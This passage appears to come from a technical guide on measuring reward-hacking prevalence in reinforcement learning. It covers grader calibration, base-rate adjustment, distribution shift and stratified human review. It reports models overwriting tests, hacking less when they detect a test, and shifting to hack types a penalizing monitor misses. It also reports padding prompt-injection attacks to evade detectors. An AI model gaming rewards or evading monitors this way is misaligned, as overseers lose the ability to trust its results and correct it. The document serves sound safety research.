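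The dataset is large enough to study rare hacks. Before training, Deng and colleagues sampled each overwrite problem 1,024 times, producing about a million labeled episodes. Their full dataset covers 325 training runs and more than 19.3 million episodes, and they plan to release it. Because each episode is labeled, a developer can mix hacks and clean episodes in any proportion. But the episodes come from fewer than 1,000 problems and two loopholes, so they contain much less information than the same number of independent episodes would. Good performance on them shows only that a grader can recognize overwritten tests and memorized examples in short programs.

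Labels for more complex agents require more than the transcript, which shows what the agent attempted. *BenchShield* also uses the grading code, the outcome record and the task configuration to determine whether the attempt affected the reward.

### Models trained to hack

Training can raise the share of hacks far above what a normal run would contain. Deng and colleagues define the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the episodes are hacks, and many of their runs reached that point. Khalifa and colleagues' Qwen model reached a prevalence of about 96%. At that prevalence, a developer who already knows the grader's false-alarm rate from a hack-free set needs only 1,000 episodes to measure a sensitivity of 90% with a standard error of about 1 percentage point.

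Such a model may have learned to repeat one exploit, so 1,000 hacks could all be versions of the same trick. Sensitivity can also depend on which model did the hacking. When GPT-5.4 scored the exploits in *Terminal Wrench* without the agents' commentary, those by Gemini 3.1 Pro were the hardest to detect, with an AUROC of 0.88, and those by GPT-5.4 itself were the easiest. A developer should therefore use hacks from the model under study where possible, or at least from several models.

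### A judge with a known bias

Scripts can't check open-ended tasks such as giving health advice, so a language-model judge usually decides the reward. A model can exploit the judge's biases, but nobody knows exactly what they are. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) got around this in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by adding a bias they chose themselves. In their environment, CHERRL, one judge scores the answer normally, and a second adds 0.5 to the reward if the answer contains a chosen feature. The features are particular words, a fixed format, phrases of blessing, and self-praise.

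The environment records the normal score and the bonus separately, so the average bonus shows how common the feature is. If the average bonus in a batch is 0.05, the second judge found the feature in 10% of the answers. This gives a known prevalence, but the second judge is a language model and can make mistakes, and an answer can contain the feature without being a hack. For example, a good answer may happen to use one of the rewarded words.

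Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with each of the four biases on two datasets, and hacking emerged in six of the eight runs. They dated its onset to the first step at which both the average bonus and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature passed their thresholds. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and took the most common result for each run, which ranged from step 68 to step 478. They caution that these dates are a working reference, not absolute human ground truth.

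They then tested whether detectors could find the onset without seeing the bonus. The best detector, an agent that compared answers from early and late in training, found all six onsets with a combined error of 120 steps. Two simpler monitors, which judged each step in isolation, missed three of the six. The main comparison includes only runs in which hacking emerged, so it gives no false-alarm rate. The other two runs could serve as controls, although some of their answers may also contain the rewarded feature.

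### Adjusting a score to a new prevalence

Many graders return a probability with their verdict, and that probability is correct only if hacks are as common as they were in the calibration data. Suppose a grader is calibrated on a set where half of all episodes are hacks, and 95% of the episodes it scores at 95% are hacks. In the running example, where hacks are much rarer, an episode with the same score has about a 0.9% chance of being a hack.

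The adjustment goes through the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more often hacks get a given score than clean episodes do. The ratio stays the same when only the prevalence changes. To find it, the developer divides the odds implied by the score by the odds of a hack in the calibration set:

likelihood ratio = [score / (1 − score)] / [old prevalence / (1 − old prevalence)]

new odds = likelihood ratio × [new prevalence / (1 − new prevalence)]

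A score of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. The odds of a hack in the half-and-half set are 1 to 1, so the likelihood ratio is 19. At a prevalence of 0.05%, the odds start at 1 to 1,999 and rise to 19 to 1,999, a probability of 0.94%. Other scores change in the same way:

| Score on a half-and-half set | Likelihood ratio | Probability at 0.05% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.05% |
| 90% | 9 | 0.45% |
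| 95% | 19 | 0.94% |
| 99% | 99 | 4.7% |
| 99.9% | 999 | 33% |
| 99.95% | 1,999 | 50% |

If only 10% of the calibration set were hacks, a score of 95% would be stronger evidence. The likelihood ratio would be 171, and the probability of a hack at 0.05% prevalence would be 7.9%. So a score is hard to interpret unless the developer also reports the share of hacks in the calibration set.

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) is one of the two usual sources for this adjustment. It derives the adjustment as part of a theory of decisions in which some mistakes are worse than others. Suppose missing a hack is 100 times as bad as reviewing a clean episode. The developer should then review any episode whose adjusted probability is above about 1%. In the running example, that threshold corresponds to a score of about 95.2% on the half-and-half set.

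*Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) covers the case in which the new prevalence is unknown. The procedure starts with a guess at the prevalence, adjusts every score to it, takes the average adjusted probability as the next guess, and repeats until the guess stops changing. If the grader only gives a yes or no, the result is the same as the Rogan–Gladen correction, except that it can't be negative. The procedure doesn't require retraining the classifier, but it needs accurate probabilities, because when hacks are rare, small errors in the scores of clean episodes can add up to more than the true hack rate.

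A percentage given by a prompted language model is not necessarily a calibrated probability. The developer can instead treat it as a score and measure the likelihood ratio directly. If 30% of known hacks and 0.1% of clean episodes score 95 or above, a score in that range has a likelihood ratio of 300. If 0.05% of all episodes are hacks, an episode with such a score has a 13% probability of being one.

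Confirming a very high likelihood ratio takes many clean episodes. Suppose half of the known hacks and none of 5,000 clean episodes get the top score. By the rule of three, up to 0.06% of clean episodes could get that score, so the likelihood ratio could be as low as about 830. At 0.05% prevalence, the probability that an episode with the top score is a hack could be as low as 29%, even though every such episode in the calibration data was a hack.

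### Telling the grader how rare hacks are

A simpler method is to state the prevalence in the grader's prompt so that the grader can adjust for it. There is little evidence that this improves its verdicts, and the most relevant experiment is not about reward hacking. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked language models with 4 to 12 billion parameters whether a person or an AI had written German texts. The prompt gave the share of AI-written texts as 20%, 50% or 80%.

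The stated share mainly changed how readily the models answered "AI". Their ability to tell the two kinds of text apart changed only slightly, and in no consistent direction. Stating the share therefore had much the same effect as moving the threshold, which a developer can do without changing the prompt.

Stating the share was also an unreliable way to move the threshold. When the stated share rises from 20% to 80%, the odds of "AI" should rise by a factor of 16. In the six base models, not yet trained as assistants, they typically rose by a factor of between 1.2 and 4. After that training, five of the six models overshot, with factors from about 39 to 56,000. The factor also depended on wording. For the trained version of Gemma 3 4B, it was about 42,000 when the sentence gave the AI share first, but about 270 when it gave the human share first. Laubrock treats the factor of 16 as a reference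 point rather than a strict standard, partly because a model's answer probabilities may not be its actual degree of belief.

Larger models might do better, and Laubrock didn't test a prevalence as low as 0.05%. At that prevalence, a grader that adjusted too much could clear nearly every episode, including most of the hacks, while one that barely adjusted would still raise thousands of false alarms.

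*CogBias* (2026), a study of cognitive biases in language models, cites earlier work in which GPT-4 neglected base rates about as often as people do in written probability problems like the taxi problem. It also cites evidence that both people and language models neglect base rates less when a problem gives counts, such as "5 in 10,000", instead of percentages, so a developer who states the prevalence should probably give it as a count. But these problems give the strength of the evidence as a number, while a grader has to judge it from a transcript.

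It is safer to leave the prevalence out of the prompt and adjust the scores afterwards. The developer usually doesn't know the prevalence, and a guess in the prompt would influence the flag rate used to estimate it. If the prompt states a prevalence, the developer has to calibrate the grader with that exact prompt, since its error rates will probably be different without it. Running the grader with and without the statement on the same known hacks and clean episodes would show whether the statement helps. The fair comparison is sensitivity at the same false-alarm rate, because a prompt that only makes the grader flag less often will reduce false alarms but also catch fewer hacks.

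## When the calibration no longer holds

Every correction assumes that the grader has the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate on the run as on the calibration data. If either rate differs, the estimate is biased, and neither a longer run nor a larger calibration set removes the bias. Prediction-powered inference meets this assumption if reviewers label a new random sample from each run.

In the table below, the developer has calibrated the grader at 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-alarm rate, and the run contains 500 hacks. Only the grader's true error rates on the run change:

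| True error rates on the run | Flags | Estimated hacks | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| As calibrated | 10,445 | 500 | 0.05% |
| False-alarm rate 1.2% | 12,444 | 2,746 | 0.27% |
| False-alarm rate 1.05% | 10,945 | 1,062 | 0.11% |
| False-alarm rate 0.9% | 9,446 | −623 | −0.06% |
| Sensitivity 80% | 10,395 | 444 | 0.04% |
| Sensitivity 45% | 10,220 | 247 | 0.02% |

A false-alarm rate of 1.2% makes the estimate more than five times too high, and a rate of 0.9% makes it negative. Each hundredth of a percentage point changes the estimate by about 112 hacks, so a rise to 1.045% doubles it and a fall to 0.955% brings it to zero. Errors in the sensitivity again affect the estimate much less.

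The confidence interval does not show that the calibration no longer holds. With 1.25 million clean labels and a true false-alarm rate of 1.2%, the 95% interval would run from about 0.24% to 0.31%, which is narrow but excludes the true prevalence.

An increase in the grader's false-alarm rate distorts the estimate less when the rate is low to begin with. If the rate rises by a fifth, the estimate goes from 500 hacks to about 720 when the starting rate is 0.1%, and to 2,746 when it is 1%.

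### The dispute over distribution shift

Lee and colleagues write that their version of the Rogan–Gladen correction "remains unbiased under distribution shift" between the calibration data and the test data, but this holds for only one kind of shift. As Fiedler (2026) notes in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, the result requires the judge's verdict to depend only on whether the response is correct. For a hack grader, the chance of a flag must depend only on whether the episode contains a hack. The same two error rates then apply at any prevalence, so the correction remains unbiased even if the share of hacks differs between the two datasets.

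That condition is stricter than the correction requires. Some hacks can be easier for the grader to recognize than others, as long as the mix of easy and difficult hacks is the same in both datasets. The same goes for clean episodes.

Fiedler studied what happens when the judge's error rates change. In the main case, a developer compares two models, calibrating the judge on one model's answers and using the result for both. Fiedler measures the judge's quality by J, its sensitivity minus its false-alarm rate, and writes ΔJ for the difference in J between the two models. A mismatch in the error rates biases the comparison by an amount that grows with 1/J.

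In one simulation, the second model was truly 5 percentage points more accurate than the first, and the judge had a J of 0.3 on the first model. When the judge's J on the second model was 0.6, the corrected comparison was further from the truth than the raw judge scores, and its intervals were less reliable.

Fiedler also compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. The judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen on the math questions, and 0.09 and 0.38 on the biology questions. In the biology comparison, shared calibration gave a confident estimate that favored the less accurate model.

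The two papers are compatible. Lee and colleagues show that a developer can reuse a calibration when only the prevalence has changed, and Fiedler shows that reusing it can give badly wrong estimates when one model's answers are harder for the judge to grade. A developer can't tell from either result which situation applies to a particular run. Fiedler therefore recommends calibrating the judge on each model separately at first and reporting J and ΔJ. If the interval for ΔJ includes zero, sharing the calibration may be safe, but Fiedler cautions that this alone is not enough to establish that it is.

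When hacks are rare, these two numbers are a poor warning that the calibration no longer holds. If the false-alarm rate in the running example rises from 1% to 1.2%, J falls only from 0.89 to 0.888, a change that few calibration sets could detect. A drop in sensitivity from 90% to 80% changes J fifty times as much but lowers the estimate by only 56 hacks. J can even stay the same while the estimate becomes useless. If the sensitivity rose to 91% and the false-alarm rate to 2%, J would still be 0.89, but the estimate would be about 11,700 hacks. A developer should therefore check the false-alarm rate on its own.

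### Harder clean episodes

The false-alarm rate can change even if the grader treats every kind of episode as before. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested detectors on agents that may have followed an attacker's instructions planted in a tool's output. One detector relied on which tools the agent had called and on simple features such as run length. It flagged 11.8% of ordinary clean runs but 38.7% of the benchmark's hard negatives, which are clean runs that are difficult to tell from attacks.

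At a 2% attack rate, the detector's precision would be 11.7% if all the clean runs were ordinary and 3.9% if they were all hard. Abbasi and colleagues conclude that a precision figure means little unless researchers also state which clean runs they used.

The same ratio between the flag rates for hard and ordinary episodes would distort the estimate in the running example. Suppose that 10% of the clean calibration episodes are hard, and that the grader flags 0.81% of the ordinary ones and 2.67% of the hard ones, or 1% of all clean calibration episodes. If 21% of the clean episodes in the run are hard, the overall rate rises to 1.2% and the developer estimates 2,746 hacks. If only 7% are hard, the estimate is negative.

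Reinforcement learning probably changes this mix constantly. A model fails many tasks early in training and fewer later, and Kezendirane found that some graders often mistake honest failures for hacks. New tasks, longer episodes and changes in writing style could have similar effects.

### Unfamiliar tools, models and attacks

Abbasi and colleagues also hid the names of the tools from their detectors, to simulate agents with tools that the detectors had not seen in training. With every name hidden, the false-alarm rate of the detector described above rose from 19.2% to 65.7%. The rate for a neural network that read the sequence of calls rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. Much of the increase occurred because the detectors had not been trained to handle unknown tools. When the researchers hid some tool names during training as well, the neural network's false-alarm rate stayed between 5.3% and 7.0%.

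A prompted language model doesn't have this gap, but its error rates can still change a lot. AlignmentCheck, a published prompt, asks a model whether an agent's latest action pursues a goal that the user did not set. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged 3.8% of clean runs on the AgentDojo benchmark and 31.3% on AgentDrift, partly because AgentDrift includes hard negatives. The monitor caught 88.3% of attacks on AgentDojo. A developer who calibrated it there and then ran it on AgentDrift's clean runs would estimate that about 33% of them were attacks.

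One response is to adjust the threshold on unlabeled data from the new setting until the grader's flag rate is the same as before. Abbasi and colleagues tried this with 200 unlabeled runs. The adjustment reduced the first detector's false alarms, but at 2% prevalence the neural network then caught only 12% to 27% of attacks. A worse problem for estimating a hack rate is that a flag rate held constant can't reflect a change in the number of hacks.

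*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four automated judges that decide whether a model's response to a dangerous request is harmful. It compared their verdicts with human labels on responses from four models under five methods of attack. Attacks can distort a model's writing, models differ in style, and some topics are harder to judge than others. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance, although earlier studies had found high agreement between such judges and people.

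The design probably makes the judges look worse than they would be on ordinary responses. People labeled only responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, and they rated 1,437 of the 6,642 (22%) as harmful. (The paper swaps the harmful and harmless percentages.) The first judge had therefore misclassified every harmless response in the set, so it is not surprising that other judges misclassified some of them too. The set also can't show how many harmful responses the first judge missed.

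The study shows how an attack can exploit a judge's errors by searching for a favorable verdict. Best-of-N attacks generate many responses to the same request, up to 10,000 in this study, and keep the one most likely to count as harmful. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one of 100 harmless responses 63% of the time. The attack then appears to succeed even though the model has produced nothing harmful.

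### Planted hacks that are too easy

Planted hacks can share features that natural hacks lack. The attacks in AgentDrift are synthetic, and each category of run has its own template. Abbasi and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the text of these runs that separated attacks from clean runs almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999. One of its strongest clues was the token "2026", which appeared in 74% of ordinary clean runs in the training data but only 5% of attacks.

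The classifier caught 76% of the attacks in AgentDrift at the threshold set in training. On AgentDojo, which contains recordings of real models under attack, its ranking was close to chance and it flagged nothing at the same threshold. A developer who calibrated it on AgentDrift and applied it to AgentDojo would estimate that there were no attacks.

This is an extreme case, because the researchers trained the classifier on the synthetic attacks. AlignmentCheck, which they did not train on either benchmark, ranked the AgentDojo runs well, with an AUROC of 0.93.

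### Stale reference data

Some detectors compare each new run with a stored set of normal runs, and that set can go out of date. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) describes such a detector for customer-service agents that fail without raising an error. It measures how far the agent's internal activations are from those in successful runs.

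They then made the airline agent's output more random and scored 150 new runs. With the old reference set, the detector's AUROC fell from 0.818 to 0.793, and with a new one it recovered to 0.814. This is weak evidence that recalibration helps, because AUROC varied by more than these changes between repeated samples of the same agent. The result also doesn't show how the false-alarm rate changed at the old threshold, which matters more for estimating a rate.

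A change elsewhere in the environment had a much larger effect. When Naagarajan and Streif replaced GPT-4o, which played the customer in these conversations, with a local open model, the AUROC of a detector that read the agent's text fell from 0.805 to 0.547. The detector that used internal activations scored 0.781 before the change and 0.810 after. A developer should therefore recheck the calibration after any change to the environment, even if the grader and the model under study stay the same.

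A new model version is another reason to recalibrate. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models it has tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and at completing covert side tasks undetected. It treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. A grader's sensitivity, if measured on an older model's hacks, could therefore be overestimated for the new model.

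### Leniency toward the grader's own family

Developers often use their own models as graders, and a model may grade related models leniently. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 includes a test for self-recognition bias. If leniency lowered the sensitivity in the running example from 90% to 60%, a developer still using the old calibration would estimate about 330 hacks instead of 500. A lenient grader would probably also raise fewer false alarms, which would change the estimate more. If the false-alarm rate also fell from 1% to 0.95%, the estimate would be about −230.

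A grader can do worse on its own model family for reasons other than leniency. In Fiedler's biology comparison, the judge Gemma 4 31B had a J of 0.18 on answers by Gemma 3, a model from its own family, and 0.53 on answers by Qwen. But Mistral Large showed nearly the same gap, so Gemma 3's answers were probably harder to judge. In *Terminal Wrench*, GPT-5.4 detected its own exploits more easily than those of other models. A developer who suspects leniency should have graders from several families read the same labeled episodes. Leniency is a plausible explanation only if a grader does unusually badly on its own family.

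### Models that recognize a test

A model may also behave differently when it thinks it is being tested. In one environment, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 34% of the time, but only 7% when told that it was being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes two experiments on models' written reasoning. Covert behavior became more common when passages in which a model recognized a test were removed, and less common when such passages were inserted into other episodes. But in other experiments, Gemini and several open-weight models behaved almost the same whether or not their reasoning mentioned a test.

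This changes the hack rate itself, so correcting for the grader's errors can't fix it. If a model would hack in 500 of a million ordinary episodes, and a test reduced its hacking by the same proportion as in the Fable 5.2 example, even a perfect grader would find only about 100 hacks in a million test episodes, which is accurate for the test but about a fifth of the ordinary rate.

A model can distort the calibration by recognizing deliberate loopholes as tests. If it often does so, the hacks it still commits come mainly from episodes in which it didn't notice the test, and these may be easier or harder to catch than the hacks in a normal run. A developer can compare how often the model mentions testing in the calibration data and in the run, but this comparison misses cases where the model recognizes a test without mentioning it.

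### Training against the grader

The error rates are least stable when the developer uses the flags in training. If flagged episodes lose reward, the hacks that the grader catches earn less, while those it misses still earn full reward. Training then favors the missed hacks, and the grader's sensitivity falls even though the grader hasn't changed.

Suppose penalties have this effect in the running example. Hacks rise from 500 to 2,000, and the grader's sensitivity falls from 90% to 20%. The grader now raises 10,380 flags, slightly fewer than before. With the old calibration, the developer would estimate 427 hacks and conclude that the penalty was working.

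Researchers compared several monitors in an environment where Qwen3-4B could overwrite the function that tested its code, the same kind of environment Deng and colleagues used in SimHack. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of episodes. After training without a monitor, it hacked about 79% of the time. The researchers then tried either penalizing the flagged episodes or removing them from training, with three runs of each.

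When the monitor made no errors, the hacking rate was about 0% with the penalty and 0.9% with removal. When the researchers added random errors that lowered the monitor's accuracy to 90%, the average hacking rate with the penalty was 15%, because hacking rose sharply in one run. A probe of the model's internal activations was only about 80% accurate during training, yet the hacking rate with the penalty stayed at 0%. With removal, hacking rose sharply in one of the probe's runs. The probe may have detected signs that precede a hack, but the researchers did not establish this. Across all the runs, they found no statistically significant relationship between a monitor's accuracy and the amount of hacking.

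The researchers also used Claude Haiku 4.5 as a judge. Its accuracy at identifying hacks was 67% on held-out data, but only about 50% during training. Penalizing flagged episodes still gave some protection, but when the researchers removed them instead, hacking took over in two of the three runs. The judge caught about 85% to 95% of hacks, so most of its errors were false alarms. A developer who had calibrated the judge before training would have used the wrong error rates during training.

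A monitor that catches 90% of hacks can still fail if hacks earn more on average than honest wrong answers. A wrong but honest answer earned 0.5 points for its format, and an undetected hack earned 3.5. The penalty reduced the reward for a detected hack to 0.5, so with 90% of hacks detected, a hack earned 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8 points on average. A penalty of 4 points would have lowered the average to −0.1, but would also have punished honest solutions more severely after a false alarm.

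In the runs where hacking took over, the monitors' accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points from the start to the end of training, but it changed little in the other runs. In one run, the model's responses grew to more than 1,000 tokens, and the judge was much less accurate on long responses. This looks like evasion, but the researchers caution that there were too few runs to be sure.

A small change to an attack can be enough to evade a detector. When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters to the planted instructions in each attack, the share of attacks that their first detector caught fell from 77% to 3%. They did not test whether the longer attacks would still work.

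### A blind spot and a way around it

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, studied a monitor that misses entire types of hack. They trained Qwen3-8B on the arithmetic game from Countdown-Code. The model could replace the test with one that always passed, remove the rule that each number must appear exactly once, or substitute an easier problem. The monitor caught every hack that replaced the test but none of the other two types.

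Before reinforcement learning, 4.7% of episodes contained a hack and 2.0% contained one that the monitor could catch, so its sensitivity was about 43%. When the researchers penalized flagged episodes, the model stopped replacing the test and instead learned to remove the rule, which it did in about 26% of episodes. The monitor's sensitivity fell to about zero. A developer who relied on the original calibration would have estimated that the model no longer hacked. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference.

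Removing flagged episodes from training isn't necessarily safer than penalizing them. In six simple environments with a much smaller model, SmolLM2-135M, both penalties and removal led to hacks that the monitor almost never caught. In one environment, the model earned extra reward for adding words such as "actually" and "indeed" to its answers, but the monitor didn't check for "indeed". With a penalty, the model learned to use "indeed" consistently.

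Ward and colleagues propose GRAFT, a method that leaves the reward unchanged and adds two small sets of parameters to the model. Flagged episodes update only one set, and unflagged episodes update both. After training, the researchers delete the set that learned from the flagged episodes. A flag never lowers the model's reward, so the model has no incentive to avoid the monitor. In the arithmetic game, the final model hacked in 1.6% of episodes, compared with 4.7% before reinforcement learning.

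They also tested GRAFT with weaker monitors in the six simple environments. The monitor flagged 100%, 50%, 25% or 10% of the hacks it could recognize, with the misses chosen at random. At every level, GRAFT led to less hacking than a penalty, and it often reduced hacking considerably even at 10%. But models trained with GRAFT often did worse on the intended task.

In a separate experiment, Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on recorded coding episodes, half of which contained hacks, and labeled only 20% of the hacks. They then tested it on 99 new tasks. The final model never hacked when the prompt told it to, while a model trained only on clean episodes did so in about 30% of tasks. Without that prompt, GRAFT's hack rate was among the lowest, but the rates for most methods were below about 5%. These results come from one training run per method.

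The researchers chose reinforcement-learning environments in which penalties would fail, so these experiments don't show how often penalties fail in practice. GRAFT also makes flag rates from training harder to interpret. In the arithmetic game, the model replaced the test in up to 38% of episodes before the researchers deleted the extra parameters. A developer has to grade new episodes from the final model to estimate how often it hacks.

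### Checks at each stage of training

If the flag rate on any part of the run is clearly below the calibrated false-alarm rate, the calibration doesn't hold there. Checking this takes no extra work, but it can't detect a rise in the false-alarm rate, because more hacks would also raise the flag rate.

To detect a rise, the developer can run the current model on hack-free control tasks at every stage of training. Suppose the grader flags 1% of the controls early in training and 1.2% later. Using the new rate lowers the estimate for the running example from 2,746 hacks back to 500. With 20,000 controls at each stage, this increase would be about two standard errors. A rise to 1.045% is enough to double the estimate, but detecting it equally well would take about 400,000 controls per stage.

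The developer can estimate the grader's sensitivity, which controls don't measure, by planting hacks in new transcripts from the current model and counting how many the grader flags. With 100 planted hacks and a sensitivity of 90%, the standard error is 3 percentage points, which is small enough to notice a drop to 45%. This test would miss a switch by the model to a type of hack that nobody has defined or planted.

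The developer should also measure the error rates separately for each environment. In the earlier example, the grader flagged 0.81% of ordinary clean episodes and 2.67% of hard ones. If these came from two environments, the developer could weight the two rates by each environment's share of the run and get the correct average of 1.2%. This takes no extra calibration episodes if each environment makes up the same share of the calibration set as of the run. If an environment makes up 1% of the calibration set but 20% of the run, the developer needs more calibration episodes from it to estimate its false-alarm rate.

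Even frequent checks leave some uncertainty, so the developer should report the estimate for a range of plausible error rates. Suppose the false-alarm rate has varied between 0.9% and 1.1% across controls from different stages and environments, and the sensitivity between 70% and 95%. The running example's flag rate of 1.0445% is then consistent with any prevalence from 0% to 0.21%, or up to about 2,100 hacks. If the checks narrow the false-alarm rate to between 0.98% and 1.02%, the prevalence range is 0.03% to 0.09%.

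If the false-alarm rate varies randomly from run to run, the developer can include that variation in the standard error. A standard deviation of 0.05 percentage points adds about 560 hacks to the uncertainty, more than the 500 hacks in the run. Labeling more of the original calibration episodes would not reduce this added uncertainty.

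## Adding human review and a second grader

A developer can avoid relying on an old calibration by having people review episodes from the run itself. Purely random review wastes reviewers' time because nearly every episode is clean. In a two-stage design, the grader sorts the episodes into flagged and unflagged groups, and reviewers then read a random sample from each. The estimate stays unbiased even if the grader's error rates have changed, because the reviewers measure the share of hacks in each group directly.

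### Sampling both groups

The developer scales each sample up to the size of its group:

estimated hacks = flagged episodes × (hacks found / flagged episodes read) + unflagged episodes × (hacks found / unflagged episodes read)

Dividing by the total number of episodes gives the hack rate. Let F and U be the sizes of the flagged and unflagged groups, m and n the numbers read from each, and a and b the shares that are hacks. Then:

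variance ≈ F² × a(1 − a)/m + U² × b(1 − b)/n

Suppose reviewers read 500 flagged and 1,000 unflagged episodes from the running example and make no mistakes. They find about 22 hacks among the flagged episodes, or 4.4%, which scales up to 460 hacks among all flagged episodes. The 95% interval is roughly 300 to 690.

The unflagged sample contains a hack only about 5% of the time. When it does, that hack counts as about 990, which raises the estimate from 460 to 1,450. The estimates average 500 over many samples, but each one either omits the hacks the grader missed or overcounts them by a factor of about 20.

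The standard error is about 240 hacks, compared with 580 for 1,500 episodes drawn at random from the whole run. With 50,000 labels, the difference is proportionally larger. Reading all 10,445 flags and 39,555 unflagged episodes gives a standard error of about 35 hacks, compared with 98 for PPI++ with the same number of random labels.

The variance formula is misleading when the unflagged sample contains no hacks. Its second term is then zero, so the interval, about 270 to 650, is as narrow as it would be if the reviewers had shown that the grader missed nothing.

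### A cheap minimum and an expensive maximum

By the rule of three, if a review of 1,000 unflagged episodes finds no hacks, up to 0.3% of that group could still be hacks, or nearly 3,000 episodes. Adding this to the upper limit for the flagged group puts the total between about 300 and 3,700 hacks. The grader's sensitivity is just as uncertain, and would be only 13% if 460 flags were true and the grader missed 3,000 hacks.

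The minimum took 500 reads, and reading every flag would raise it to 450. Lowering the maximum takes far more work:

| Unflagged episodes read | Most missed hacks possible if none are found | Chance of finding none when 50 were missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,970 | 95% |
| 5,000 | 590 | 78% |
| 10,000 | 300 | 60% |
| 30,000 | 100 | 21% |

Reviewer error makes the maximum even less certain. If reviewers recognize only 80% of hacks, the limit of 3,000 becomes 3,700. If they wrongly confirm one clean episode among the 1,000, the estimate rises by 990.

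A low rate of hacks among unflagged episodes is weak evidence that the grader works. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives a formula for the errors that remain after review, which in the terms used here is:

hack rate among unflagged episodes = prevalence × (1 − sensitivity) / (1 − flag rate)

In the running example, this rate is 0.005%, so 99.995% of unflagged episodes are clean. But if the grader had flagged the same number of episodes at random, 99.95% of the rest would still be clean. Once the prevalence and flag rate are fixed, sensitivity and the remaining hack rate can each be calculated from the other, so a developer who reports both gives no more evidence than one who reports either.

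### Reading where hacks are likely

The developer can lower the maximum by dividing the unflagged episodes into groups, or strata, and reading more from the suspicious ones. Reward is a good first way to divide them, because an episode that earned none can't contain a successful hack. Suppose 200,000 episodes in the running example earned full reward and the rest earned none. If the developer read 1,000 unflagged episodes with full reward and found no hacks, the maximum would be about 590 missed hacks instead of 3,000.

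Held-out tests can divide the rewarded episodes further. Suppose 2,000 of the unflagged ones failed these tests, and that group contains 40 of the 50 missed hacks. With 1,500 reads in total, typical results would be:

| Group | Episodes | True hacks | Read | Found | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward, flagged | 2,445 | 450 | 300 | 55 | 448 | 350–565 |
| Full reward, unflagged, failed held-out tests | 2,000 | 40 | 200 | 4 | 40 | 11–101 |
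| Full reward, unflagged, passed held-out tests | 195,555 | 10 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0–587 |
| No reward | 800,000 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

Adding the limits puts the total between about 360 and 1,250, compared with 300 to 3,700 for the same amount of reading without these groups. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from episodes that passed the held-out tests, which the developer can't skip because some shortcuts pass those tests.

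Because the reviewers read the groups at different rates, each hack they find must be weighted by one divided by its episode's chance of being read. A hack in the second group counts as 10 hacks, and one in the third group as about 196. Without weighting, dividing the 59 hacks found by the 1,500 episodes read would give a hack rate of 3.9%, about 80 times the true rate. *Flexible Two-Phase studies for rare exposures* describes the same approach in epidemiology, where researchers collect cheap information on everyone, oversample the rarest combinations for detailed study, and then correct for the oversampling.

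The developer can also give each episode its own chance of being read, which is called importance sampling. For a fixed amount of reading, the estimate's variance is lowest when this chance is roughly proportional to the square root of the probability that the episode is a hack. In the running example, flagged episodes are about 850 times as likely to be hacks as unflagged ones, so reviewers should read them at about 29 times the rate. The developer has to guess these probabilities. Bad guesses make the estimate less precise but don't bias it, as long as every episode that could be a hack has some chance of being read.

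*Needle in a Haystack* (Marchant, 2020) develops a version that updates these chances as labels arrive. It was designed for problems such as record linkage, where only one case in a million may be positive.

Reviewers can also use a grader's scores to choose what to read, but they can still miss hacks with low scores. In *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?*, Metzger (2026) had language models score translations from Pali, an ancient Indian language, for risk of error. Reviewing the riskiest 10% would have caught 81.6% of the major errors, as judged by other models that could consult a human translation. By the formula above, the rate of major errors in the other 90% was still about a fifth of the overall rate. These scores came from models generally considered stronger than the ones that produced the translations, and scoring models from the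 translators' own tier did clearly worse.

### An audit of benchmark transcripts

In a July 2026 study, *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues used this kind of design and still got wide intervals. They built graders, which they call scanners, for four kinds of benchmark flaw, including access to the correct answer, which can let a model pass without doing the task. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored each transcript from 0 to 3, and a score of 2 or more counted as a flag.

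The researchers aimed to review 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts per benchmark for each kind of flaw, then weighted the results by the chance of selection. They had calculated that about 100 verified violations would give a useful estimate of sensitivity, with an interval of about ±8.5 points if the true value were 85%. No category reached 100. The results for GPT-5.4 were:

| Flaw | Verified violations | Flagged by GPT-5.4 | Weighted sensitivity | 95% interval |
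|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the answer | 62 | 52 | 70% | 58–84% |
| Ambiguous answer format | 20 | 14 | 25% | 13–51% |
| Answer easy to guess | 19 | 18 | 93% | 80–100% |
| Tool failure | 10 | 9 | 74% | 42–100% |

The weights matter most for ambiguous answer formats. GPT-5.4 flagged 14 of the 20 violations that reviewers verified, an unweighted sensitivity of 70%, but its weighted sensitivity was 25%. The six violations it missed came from groups in which reviewers had read only a small share of the transcripts, so each represented many others.

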